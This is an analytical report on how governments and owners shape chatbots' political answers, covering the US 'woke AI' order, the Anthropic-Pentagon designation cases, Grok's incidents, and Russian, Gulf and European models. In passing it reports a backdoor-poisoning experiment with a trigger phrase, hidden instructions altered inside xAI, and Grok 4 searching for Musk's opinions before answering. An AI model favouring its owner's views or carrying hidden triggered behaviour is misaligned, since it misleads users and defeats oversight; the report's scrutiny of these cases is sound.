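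DFRLab's results don't fully support its conclusion that training data "has already been compromised". A model that can complete an RT article has stored the text, but it may still label the story false when asked about it. The lab also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. That experiment trained models to output gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is much easier than changing how they describe a war covered by millions of other pages.

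Technical accidents also affect which pro-Beijing material models can learn from. DFRLab found that Common Crawl had saved many pages from Glassbridge, a group of pro-Beijing websites run by Chinese public relations firms, but the ones it checked were empty. The sites load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run. Press releases on the same sites loaded without JavaScript, and Llama could reproduce one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq war.

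## How far does the US government influence American models?

The US government influences American models mainly as a customer, by attaching conditions to what its agencies buy. Federal law doesn't require chatbots to pass a political review before launch. In 2025 President Trump used purchasing conditions to discourage answers he considers "woke", though it is unclear whether any model's answers changed as a result. In 2026 the Pentagon shut out Anthropic for refusing to let it use Claude for every lawful purpose, but that dispute was about military use of the model, not its answers to the public. The clearest case of political interference with an American model's answers is xAI's Grok, where the evidence points to the company and its owner, Elon Musk, rather than the government.

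### An order about what agencies buy

Trump signed the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), also known as Executive Order 14319, on 23 July 2025. It tells the heads of federal agencies to buy only language models that developers have built according to two principles:

- Truth-seeking. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
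- Ideological neutrality. A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order binds agencies, not developers, and says the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. A company that sells nothing to the government can ignore it. But developers usually adapt one model for many customers, so a condition on federal purchases could change the model that all customers receive. A developer could avoid this by giving agencies a version with its own hidden instructions.

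On 11 December 2025, Russell Vought, who directs the White House budget office, issued detailed guidance to agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He told them to put the principles into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, into existing ones. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on the subject to its contracting staff in May.

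Vendors must supply at least the model's acceptable use policy, a summary of its training and test results, guides for users, and a channel for complaints. An agency can also ask for the hidden instructions, the filters and the results of any bias tests. It can ask which training took place abroad and what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". That wording covers China, the European Union and California, but Vought does not ask vendors to disclose changes they made to satisfy the federal government.

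If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default. Under the order, a vendor that has had a reasonable period to fix the problem must then pay the cost of removing the model. Vought also tells agencies to describe the requirements as "material" to payment. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false statement material to payment can owe triple damages. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, therefore tells vendors to review the new clauses carefully.

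The requirements have large exemptions. They do not apply to national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to follow them there too. They also do not cover AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. Agencies that obtain a model under a free open-source licence only have to make their own checks, so the mandatory terms would not apply to downloaded copies of Llama, or of Qwen if other rules allowed it. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

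### Who decides what counts as a dogma?

All three of the order's examples of bias come from one side of American politics. One is the images of popes and Vikings, which match those produced by Google's Gemini. The others are a model that would not celebrate the achievements of white people and one that objected to "misgendering" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Vought's version of the neutrality principle omits the words "such as DEI", so a model trained to flatter conservatives would also break the rule as written. But officials who serve the president decide what to complain about, and a cautious vendor will pay most attention to what the president dislikes.

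The rule is also easier to satisfy than its title suggests, because the order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or test results. A developer could therefore keep some political judgements as long as it is open about them. Hickok (2026), in the legal magazine Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for scrutinising existing contracts only weakly.

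The order and the memo are evidence that the government has put pressure on developers, but they are not evidence that this pressure has changed models' answers. Neither document requires anyone to compare models from before and after July 2025.

In October 2025, OpenAI published a comparison of models released before and after the order. It reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less political bias than earlier ones on about 500 prompts. But GPT-5 came out on 7 August, only 15 days after Trump signed the order. OpenAI must have finished most of the training before the signing, so the order can explain little of the improvement. OpenAI also designed the test and used one of its own models as the judge.

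Companies had other reasons to move in the same direction. In April 2025, before any order, Meta said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted Llama 4 to be more balanced. This would be state influence only if Meta was trying to please the new president, which it had good reason to do. It may instead have been responding to its customers or acting on its own view of fairness.

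### "All lawful uses"

The order exempts national security systems, the area in which the government had its most serious confrontation with a developer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account, and neither side disputes most of its facts.

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic had loosened its usage policy for the Pentagon to allow the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these prohibitions, gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting,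 and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace the restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

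On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its restrictions on use. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to it.

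Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. The reasons for it were in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, dated three days after the announcement.

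### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified work. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said it shared Anthropic's concerns and had ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The published wording on weapons covered cases where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. A few days later, after criticism from its own staff and others, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

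Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would hold whatever the law allowed. OpenAI's similar-sounding terms mostly restated existing legal limits, which it said would continue to apply as they stood at signing even if the government later relaxed them. The difference matters for uses that are legal today, such as analysing data about Americans that the government has bought from brokers. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's technical safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained. He had a competitive motive to do so, and OpenAI could reply that a safeguard inside the system does more than a prohibition the supplier cannot enforce.

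Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Former judges and retired senior officers also filed briefs.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company brought two cases on 9 March. Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that it challenged the designation under section 3252 of the military's procurement code in a federal trial court in California. It challenged the one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

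Anthropic won the first ruling on 26 March, when Judge Rita Lin in California suspended Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the section 3252 designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that the directives would have barred the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, and a company that used Claude for customer service from working for the military. The government had never before applied the label to an American company. After the ruling, it removed the labels and reopened access to Claude, according to PBS News' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

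By then, the government's lawyers had greatly narrowed the ban Hegseth announced. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, records their assurance that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. But companies had to decide what to do before the lawyers corrected him. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it in alarm.

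The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the judges expected the company to "suffer some irreparable harm" but gave more weight to the Pentagon's freedom to choose its technology during an active military conflict.

In her final ruling on 27 August, Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that the company did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. She made the order against the directives permanent, but left the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully and buy from someone else.

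On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed report by a small news site, shows that the outcome depended largely on the wording of each law. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system. The majority read the 2018 law as covering "any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function. That definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", the majority wrote. It had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of section 3252, which is narrower.

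Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside verbs such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so she thought the word had to mean something deceptive and subversive, not the open enforcement of a contract. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026), a legal commentary, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* is a useful record of the case, but it accidentally reverses Henderson's conclusion.

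### Was Claude a danger to the Pentagon?

The government's case is better than Trump's and Hegseth's posts suggest. An elected government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out, and a commander who relies on a model has to know that it will work. In his memo, Michael cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. He asked whether the company might one day disable its software. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), a lawyer at the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

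Anthropic answered that it had no such control. It submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed it. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract. Amodei had confirmed before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation, and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

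The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk that Anthropic might secretly train future versions to behave differently. The D.C. Circuit's majority found this risk sufficient, since the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

Hidden behaviour in a new version is a real risk, as it is with a Chinese model in a power station. But every developer that supplies updates poses this risk, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this way than any other "black box" model. The government's case therefore depended on whether Anthropic deserved less trust than other developers, and the officials' conduct counts against that. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are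 very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the press reported that the National Security Agency had started using it.

The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted against Anthropic. Judge Lin concluded that the company's public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment, based on the timing, the language of the two posts and complaints in the memo about the company's dealings with the press. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused an essential contract term, not because of its "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) also highlights this finding.

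That last phrase is about Amodei's long-standing views on regulation, but Judge Lin focused mainly on his public attack on the Pentagon's demand. The refused term may well explain why the Pentagon wanted a different supplier. It does not explain why Trump barred Claude from every civilian agency, or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from companies whose other work had nothing to do with the military, and retaliation is a better explanation for both.

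Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. At the start of December, one of Anthropic's two designations had been overturned and the other was still in force. The practical damage may outlast both, since Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude in its classified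 work.

### Pressure on terms is not pressure on answers

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted the company to change a contract. It did not ask for different answers about Trump, immigration or the 2020 election, and Anthropic could have agreed to every demand without changing the weights of the public version of Claude. The dispute is strong evidence that the US government tries to control what models may be used for, but it is not by itself evidence that the government controls the answers models give.

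The two can overlap, since a user with permission for a task still needs a model that will perform it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, presumably because they concerned dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to make the model usable for this work. The government did affect a model's refusals, but this was also ordinary customer service, and other users' answers need not have changed.

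Fear of similar treatment could also influence other developers. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Henderson warned that whoever replaced it would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being treated as a national security threat. Trump's post also attacked the company's supposed politics, so a rival might decide not only to avoid restrictive contracts but also to keep its model from giving answers that look left-wing. Changing a model for that reason would be state influence, even if no official had asked for the change.

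Anthropic kept its two prohibitions, which suggests that federal pressure has limits when a company earns most of its money from customers other than the government. The government pointed out in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen, and Judge Lin replied that her injunction had protected the company in the meantime. A small developer that depended on military contracts might have given in before a court could intervene.

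### Grok and its owner

Grok, which answers questions on Musk's social network X and in its own app, is a good test of whether one can tell an owner's influence from a state's. Its owner, Musk, also worked for the Trump administration as a special government employee until the end of May 2025.

| 2025 | What happened | Explanation from xAI or Musk |
|---|---|---|
| February | Users found a hidden instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | A new employee added it without approval |
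| May | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects | Someone made an unauthorised change to its hidden instructions |
| July | Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | An update made it imitate users' posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours |
| July | Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested political questions | The model reasoned that it should find out what xAI or Musk thought |
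| November | Grok rated Musk above famous athletes and thinkers | Users had manipulated it with adversarial prompts |

Most of these failures came from run-time controls, which is why xAI could reverse them within hours or days. The exception is Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's views before answering. xAI says it never instructed the model to do this, and it had to add an instruction that answers should come from the model's own analysis. If that is right, a model can favour its owner because it has learned who owns it.

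The explanations differ in how far they excuse the company. An unauthorised change means someone inside xAI could rewrite Grok's politics without review. After the May incident, the company promised to publish Grok's hidden instructions and check changes to them. Even if nobody at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler, someone there wrote the instruction behind the July posts, which was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

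The evidence for what caused a model's political shift is also better for Grok than in most cases. In September 2025 the New York Times reported the results of putting 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By July, its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those on government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues. Musk had complained publicly about particular answers and promised to fix them, and some soon changed as he wished. This makes a convincing case for owner influence, even if the overall shift was more mixed than he may have wanted.

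The case for state influence is much weaker. The February instruction protected Trump while Musk was working for him, and the South African replies appeared two days after the administration welcomed a first group of white South Africans as refugees. Both facts are grounds for suspicion. But Musk had promoted the same claims about South Africa before he had any government role, and there is no public evidence that an official asked for either change. An owner's decisions at his company are not all acts of state just because he also works for the government. Identifying who made each change and seeing any instructions they received would settle the matter.

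The government's reaction to Grok suggests that officials are readier to object to some slants than to others. Six days after Grok's posts about Hitler, the Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling as for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Nine days later, Trump signed his order on ideological bias, which did not include Grok among its examples. This is not evidence that the government shaped Grok's answers.

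### Attorneys general, state laws and testing

The most direct official complaint about a political answer came from the state of Missouri. In July 2025 its attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had reportedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He called this a possible deceptive business practice and demanded internal records. A lawsuit would probably have failed, because a ranking of presidents is an opinion and the First Amendment protects it. But answering such a demand is still expensive, and a company can avoid another one by training its model not to rank presidents. Users would see such a refusal as neutral, even though an official's threat had caused it.

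Most pressure from attorneys general has concerned other harms. In August 2025, 44 of them warned AI companies about chatbots that hold sexual conversations with children. In December, more than 40 wrote about "sycophantic and delusional" answers and asked for independent tests before release. California's attorney general investigated xAI in January 2026 after Grok produced sexualised images of real people. This pressure also affects what models produce and fits the definition of state influence, but few people would call it political censorship.

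States have passed laws too. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It does not regulate political content. Trump opposes many state AI laws, and on the day Vought issued his memo he signed another order, which set up a Justice Department team to challenge them in court. In the order, he singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, saying it might force models to give false results. The order cannot cancel a state law; only a court or Congress can do that.

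Pre-release testing could give officials more leverage over developers than letters do if testers had the power to delay a launch. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the government's AI institute, now CAISI, access to new models before release. The agreements were voluntary and covered safety risks and capabilities, not political opinions. Anthropic also briefed senior officials on Mythos before making it available outside the company, while it was suing the government. Such contact is useful when a model can find dangerous flaws in software, but it happens in private, so an outsider could not tell a security warning from a political request.

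### American and Chinese instruments compared

| Instrument | Who is bound | When it applies | Content or conduct | Sanction | Can courts overturn it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Executive Order 14319 and budget office memo | Federal agencies and, by contract, their vendors | On purchase and during the contract | Truthfulness and ideological neutrality | Termination; vendor pays removal costs | Yes. A vendor can contest a termination or bring a constitutional claim |
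| US: supply chain designations | The named company and contractors on covered work | When an official finds a risk | No required content; here, terms of use | Exclusion from defence systems | Yes. One court overturned a designation and another upheld one |
| US: state attorneys general | Companies doing business in the state | Usually after release | Mostly deception and harm to children; once, a ranking of presidents | Investigations, lawsuits, civil penalties | Yes |
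| China: 2023 Interim Measures and the national standard | Providers of services to the public in mainland China | Before launch and afterwards | "Core socialist values" and a list of prohibited content | Warnings, suspension, prosecution | Hardly. A company can sue over a penalty, but courts cannot strike down the Measures |

China's rules apply to every chatbot offered to the mainland public. A company that openly rejects them cannot keep selling there, whereas an American developer can refuse the federal government's conditions and still sell to everyone else. Chinese rules also protect the ruling party's authority and the nation's image, while the American order requires neutrality, though officials may interpret that selectively. An American company may legally offer a chatbot that calls the president a fascist, but a Chinese company could not offer one that said the same of China's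 leader.

The courts are the other large difference. Chinese courts work under the Party's leadership, and the law on suing officials does not let them annul rules issued by central ministries. In the United States, Judge Lin suspended a presidential instruction within a month and later found it unconstitutional. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling shows that American judges leave the executive wide discretion once it invokes national security, and the designation in that case has stayed in force since March.

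China's system is also more predictable in one respect, because companies know they must pass a review and roughly what it tests. An American company under government pressure may have three days to answer and no clear rule to follow. Anthropic had held a security clearance and worked under the same two prohibitions for years before officials decided it was a threat. But American pressure affects far fewer models and leaves companies far more room to refuse.

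## What is known about models from Russia, Europe, the Gulf and elsewhere?

Russia is the clearest case outside China of a state shaping its country's chatbots. In a small test in January 2026, Alice, an assistant from the Russian company Yandex, gave the Kremlin's version in six of seven Russian-language answers about the war in Ukraine. Two years earlier, a Yandex executive had said that a bad answer would probably have got the chatbot banned. There is little evidence from the Gulf, although governments control most of the main developers there. European law restricts illegal speech but does not prescribe a political line. In comparisons across several regions, neither the developer's country nor the language of the question consistently explains more of the difference in chatbots' answers.

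### State money and borrowed weights

Many governments want a model of their own, and some own the developer or pay for the work.

| Model | Developer | The state's role |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat (Russia) | Sber | The state controls the bank |
| YandexGPT, Alice (Russia) | Yandex | Private Russian investors have owned it since 2024 |
| Jais (UAE) | G42 and a state university | The president's brother, who is national security adviser, chairs G42 |
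| Falcon (UAE) | Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi's government funds it |
| ALLaM (Saudi Arabia) | The state data authority, now Humain | The sovereign wealth fund controls Humain |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral AI | Private, with a state investment bank among its shareholders |
| Teuken (Germany) | OpenGPT-X, a research consortium | The economy ministry funded it |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | ETH Zurich and EPFL | Both are public universities |

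A model presented as national may be built on foreign weights. Almost all of Russia's major models build on foreign ones, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). South Korea has tried to prevent this. In January 2026 its government dropped the internet company Naver from a state-backed competition to build a national model because part of Naver's entry used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The rule behind that decision concerns where a model comes from, not its politics.

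### Alice and the war in Ukraine

Policy Genome, a research project founded by Ihor Samokhodskyi, put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian. One asked who provoked the war, and another whether Ukraine had staged the 2022 massacre of civilians in Bucha. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) reports that Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused none of the questions in that language, but refused 86% of them in English. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86% to 95% correctly and never endorsed the propaganda outright, though they sometimes presented documented facts as matters of perspective. DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian but used Kremlin terms in 29% of its Russian answers.

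Two evaluators scored 126 answers, according to the Lithuanian website Res Publica. That works out to one answer per question, language and chatbot, so 86% means six answers out of seven and 29% means two. The percentages are therefore very rough, but the gap between Alice and the American chatbots in Russian is too wide to be due to chance.

Samokhodskyi asked Alice in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged, and it wrote a correct answer, then replaced it with a refusal (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *Russia's war in Ukraine*). The underlying model could evidently state the facts, and a run-time filter removed the answer, much as DeepSeek's app does with answers about Tiananmen. Alice's answers in Russian could have come from training data, post-training or hidden instructions. Samokhodskyi calls the overwriting deliberate censorship, but he writes in *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and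 Propaganda* that his method does not aim to prove intent or cause.

Yandex's own explanation is better evidence of why its assistant, Alice, avoids some questions. In May 2024 officials complained that Alice would not discuss Bucha or the status of the occupied regions of Donetsk and Luhansk. Alexander Kraynov, the company's head of AI development, replied that avoiding the answer was the best it could do, "because if we had answered badly, we would have most likely been banned altogether", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024). Since March 2022, spreading "false information" about Russia's armed forces has been punishable by up to 15 years in prison, and courts have treated statements that contradict the defence ministry as false. Studies of refusals by Chinese models mostly lack this kind of testimony from developers.

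The officials had not asked for silence, though. Valery Fadeyev, who heads the president's human rights council, said ChatGPT at least gave both sides. Another council member, Igor Ashmanov, objected to this and said a child should get one answer. By 2026 Alice was giving one answer in Russian, so it appears to have moved from evading questions to repeating the official line. But nobody asked both versions the same questions, and Kraynov's remark explains only the evasion.

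### How restricted are the other Russian models?

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 14 models described 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and most often about people born in Russia. Both sometimes gave the same prewritten refusal to different questions, which suggests a filter.

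Yet YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish, which Russian censorship does not obviously explain. American models' refusals can also vary by subject and language. Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. In an earlier study by Urman and Makhortykh, cited in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), Google's Bard refused 90% of questions about Putin in Russian and 19% in English. A high refusal rate in Russian is therefore weak evidence of Russian state influence without other support, such as Kraynov's statement in Yandex's case.

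GigaChat may answer politically sensitive questions more freely when it is run outside Sber's own service. In *iva's Shortform*, a user of the forum LessWrong put 21 questions that are sensitive in Russia to a copy of GigaChat 3 running outside that service. In Russian, it refused three and gave three pro-Russian answers. Qwen gave 19 pro-Beijing answers to 21 equivalent questions about China. The test was informal, and Claude both wrote the questions and analysed the answers, but the result is consistent with Sber relying more on filters than on training to control what GigaChat says.

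In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025), even the Russian model GigaChat-Max preferred American accounts of history. Given two national accounts of the same event, it chose the American one over the Soviet one 64% of the time and over the Chinese one 71% of the time. When the researchers named the country behind each account, it chose the American account over the Chinese one only 14% of the time and usually called both equally correct, so it had probably favoured the American accounts for their wording rather than their country. One of the researchers works at Sber AI, which develops GigaChat, and the study covered disputes such as the Korean War, which are much safer subjects in Russia than Bucha.

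Russia's first law on large AI models took effect on 1 September 2026, too late to explain any of these results. According to Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026), the law creates two kinds of approved model, "sovereign" models, which must be entirely Russian, and "national" models, which may include foreign components. Both must comply with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values", according to the Association of European Businesses' *Russia adopted its first AI law*.

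Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026) write in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* that developers get state support and possibly protected markets in return. The new Russian law makes political conformity a condition of official favour, whereas China requires it before a public chatbot can launch. The difference may be small in practice, because the main developers (Sber, Yandex, T-Bank and MTS) all depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill.

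### The Gulf: strong state control, few political tests

Gulf governments have the means and the laws to influence their models. A 2021 Emirati law, for example, punishes online rumours and mockery of the state. Researchers have done little to compare how Jais, Falcon, ALLaM and foreign models answer questions about Gulf rulers or political prisoners.

The nearest substitute is a 2024 study by Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. In it, 19 models described 3,991 political figures, then each rated how favourable its own descriptions were. Jais and Silma, the latter from a Saudi company, were at the conservative and nationalist extreme. They gave lower ratings than models from elsewhere to people associated with human rights, equality and minorities.

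This is weak evidence of influence by Gulf governments. Jais and Silma answered in Arabic and English, while many of the other models also answered in French, Spanish, Russian or Chinese, so some of the gap may come from the use of Arabic. Silma is also a retrained version of Google's Gemma. The version of Jais tested had 30 billion parameters, compared with up to 375 billion in *Jais 3* (2026), so the result may not hold for current models.

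*Computational Orientalism* (2026) found that Falcon, despite coming from Abu Dhabi, gave more stereotyped accounts of the Middle East than GPT-4. The researchers reject any explanation based on geography, because the two models differ in too many other ways. One problem with their scoring is that they marked GPT-4 down for calling political participation in the region "restricted" and "state-controlled", which is accurate for several Gulf monarchies.

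Safety scores have a similar weakness. *Jais 2* (2026) reports that the larger version of the model averaged 88.7 on Arabic safety tests chosen by its developers, just ahead of a Falcon model at 87.6. But whether an answer counts as safe depends on who is judging. *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2024) evaluated answers on disputed subjects from both a government's and an opposition's standpoint, and found more harmful answers about repression and human rights when it took the government's. A model could therefore score well by avoiding the criticism that an independent user wants to read.

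The most direct evidence of a Gulf government seeking political influence over a model concerns ChatGPT, an American model. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI was working with G42 in February 2026 on a version for the Emirati government. An unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI planned to make the changes through post-training.

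OpenAI would still offer its global version to the Emirati public, but would block what local law prohibits and tell users when it did so. Users would notice this kind of censorship much more easily than a slanted answer. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, also owns shares in OpenAI, so the Emirati leadership has influence as both customer and investor. The report describes what the client wanted but doesn't show how a finished model answers.

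### Mistral and Apertus

Mistral shows some signs of favouring its home country, France, but the evidence is weak. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave models short stories about conflicts between two countries and asked which had acted more justifiably. Mistral's odds were about four to one against France in English and about three to two in favour in French. The English result is unreliable because Mistral had only a 9% probability of giving either of the permitted answers. Bladon and Bent write that only Mistral favoured France, but their table shows that Google's Gemma favoured France slightly more than Mistral did in French.

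In the test by Noels and colleagues, Mistral had the second-highest refusal rate among the Western models, after Gemini. It refused most often in Arabic, though some of the replies that the researchers counted as refusals only state that the model has no information about the person in question. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral's positions were also the easiest to change by rewording the prompt. None of these results suggests influence by the French state.

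Apertus should be easier to examine, because its developers published their training data and methods as well as the weights. They also wrote a "Swiss AI Charter", based on values such as neutrality and consensus, to guide its answers on controversial subjects. Rules written by a public institution could count as state influence in the broad sense, but users can at least read them and object. The comparisons by Buyl, Noels, and Bladon and Bent don't include Apertus, so there is little evidence yet about its politics, despite its openness.

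### What European law requires, and the American complaint

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of China's "core socialist values" and does not prescribe what models say about a government or party. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, summarise their training data and respect copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". Chatbots must disclose that they are machines, and companies may not use manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. The Act's vaguest passage, in the preamble, lists harm to democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among the possible systemic risks.

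The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals more directly with content. It requires very large platforms and search engines to reduce risks such as illegal content and harm to "civic discourse", with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. These rules cover Grok's posts on X. National law determines most of what is illegal. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and in November 2025 Paris prosecutors extended an investigation of X to a French-language post in which Grok claimed that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection.

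American officials call such rules censorship. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship". That July, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee argued that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes platforms apply European speech rules worldwide, because separate rules for each region are expensive to run. They cited a European Commission workshop that treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech in a post with a meme calling a Muslim woman a terrorist. The Commission replies that the DSA does not require anyone to remove lawful content, and that platforms make most removals under their own terms.

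A ban on Holocaust denial counts as censorship under Pan and Xu's definition, which covers any content restriction that a government mandates. The worry about vague duties is also reasonable, since a company facing a huge fine may block lawful opinions to be safe. But the comparison with authoritarian states fails on the most important point, because EU law does not protect those in power from criticism. Some national laws come closer to doing so, such as Germany's, which punishes insults to politicians more heavily than other insults. Researchers could test the American claim by comparing the same chatbot's political answers to users in Europe and the United States.

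### India's complaint about Gemini

The best-documented Indian case also concerns an American model. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it answered that some experts had described his policies that way. A minister said the answer broke Indian law, and Google said Gemini was not always reliable on political subjects. On 1 March the government told companies to seek permission before releasing undertested models, but it dropped the demand two weeks later.

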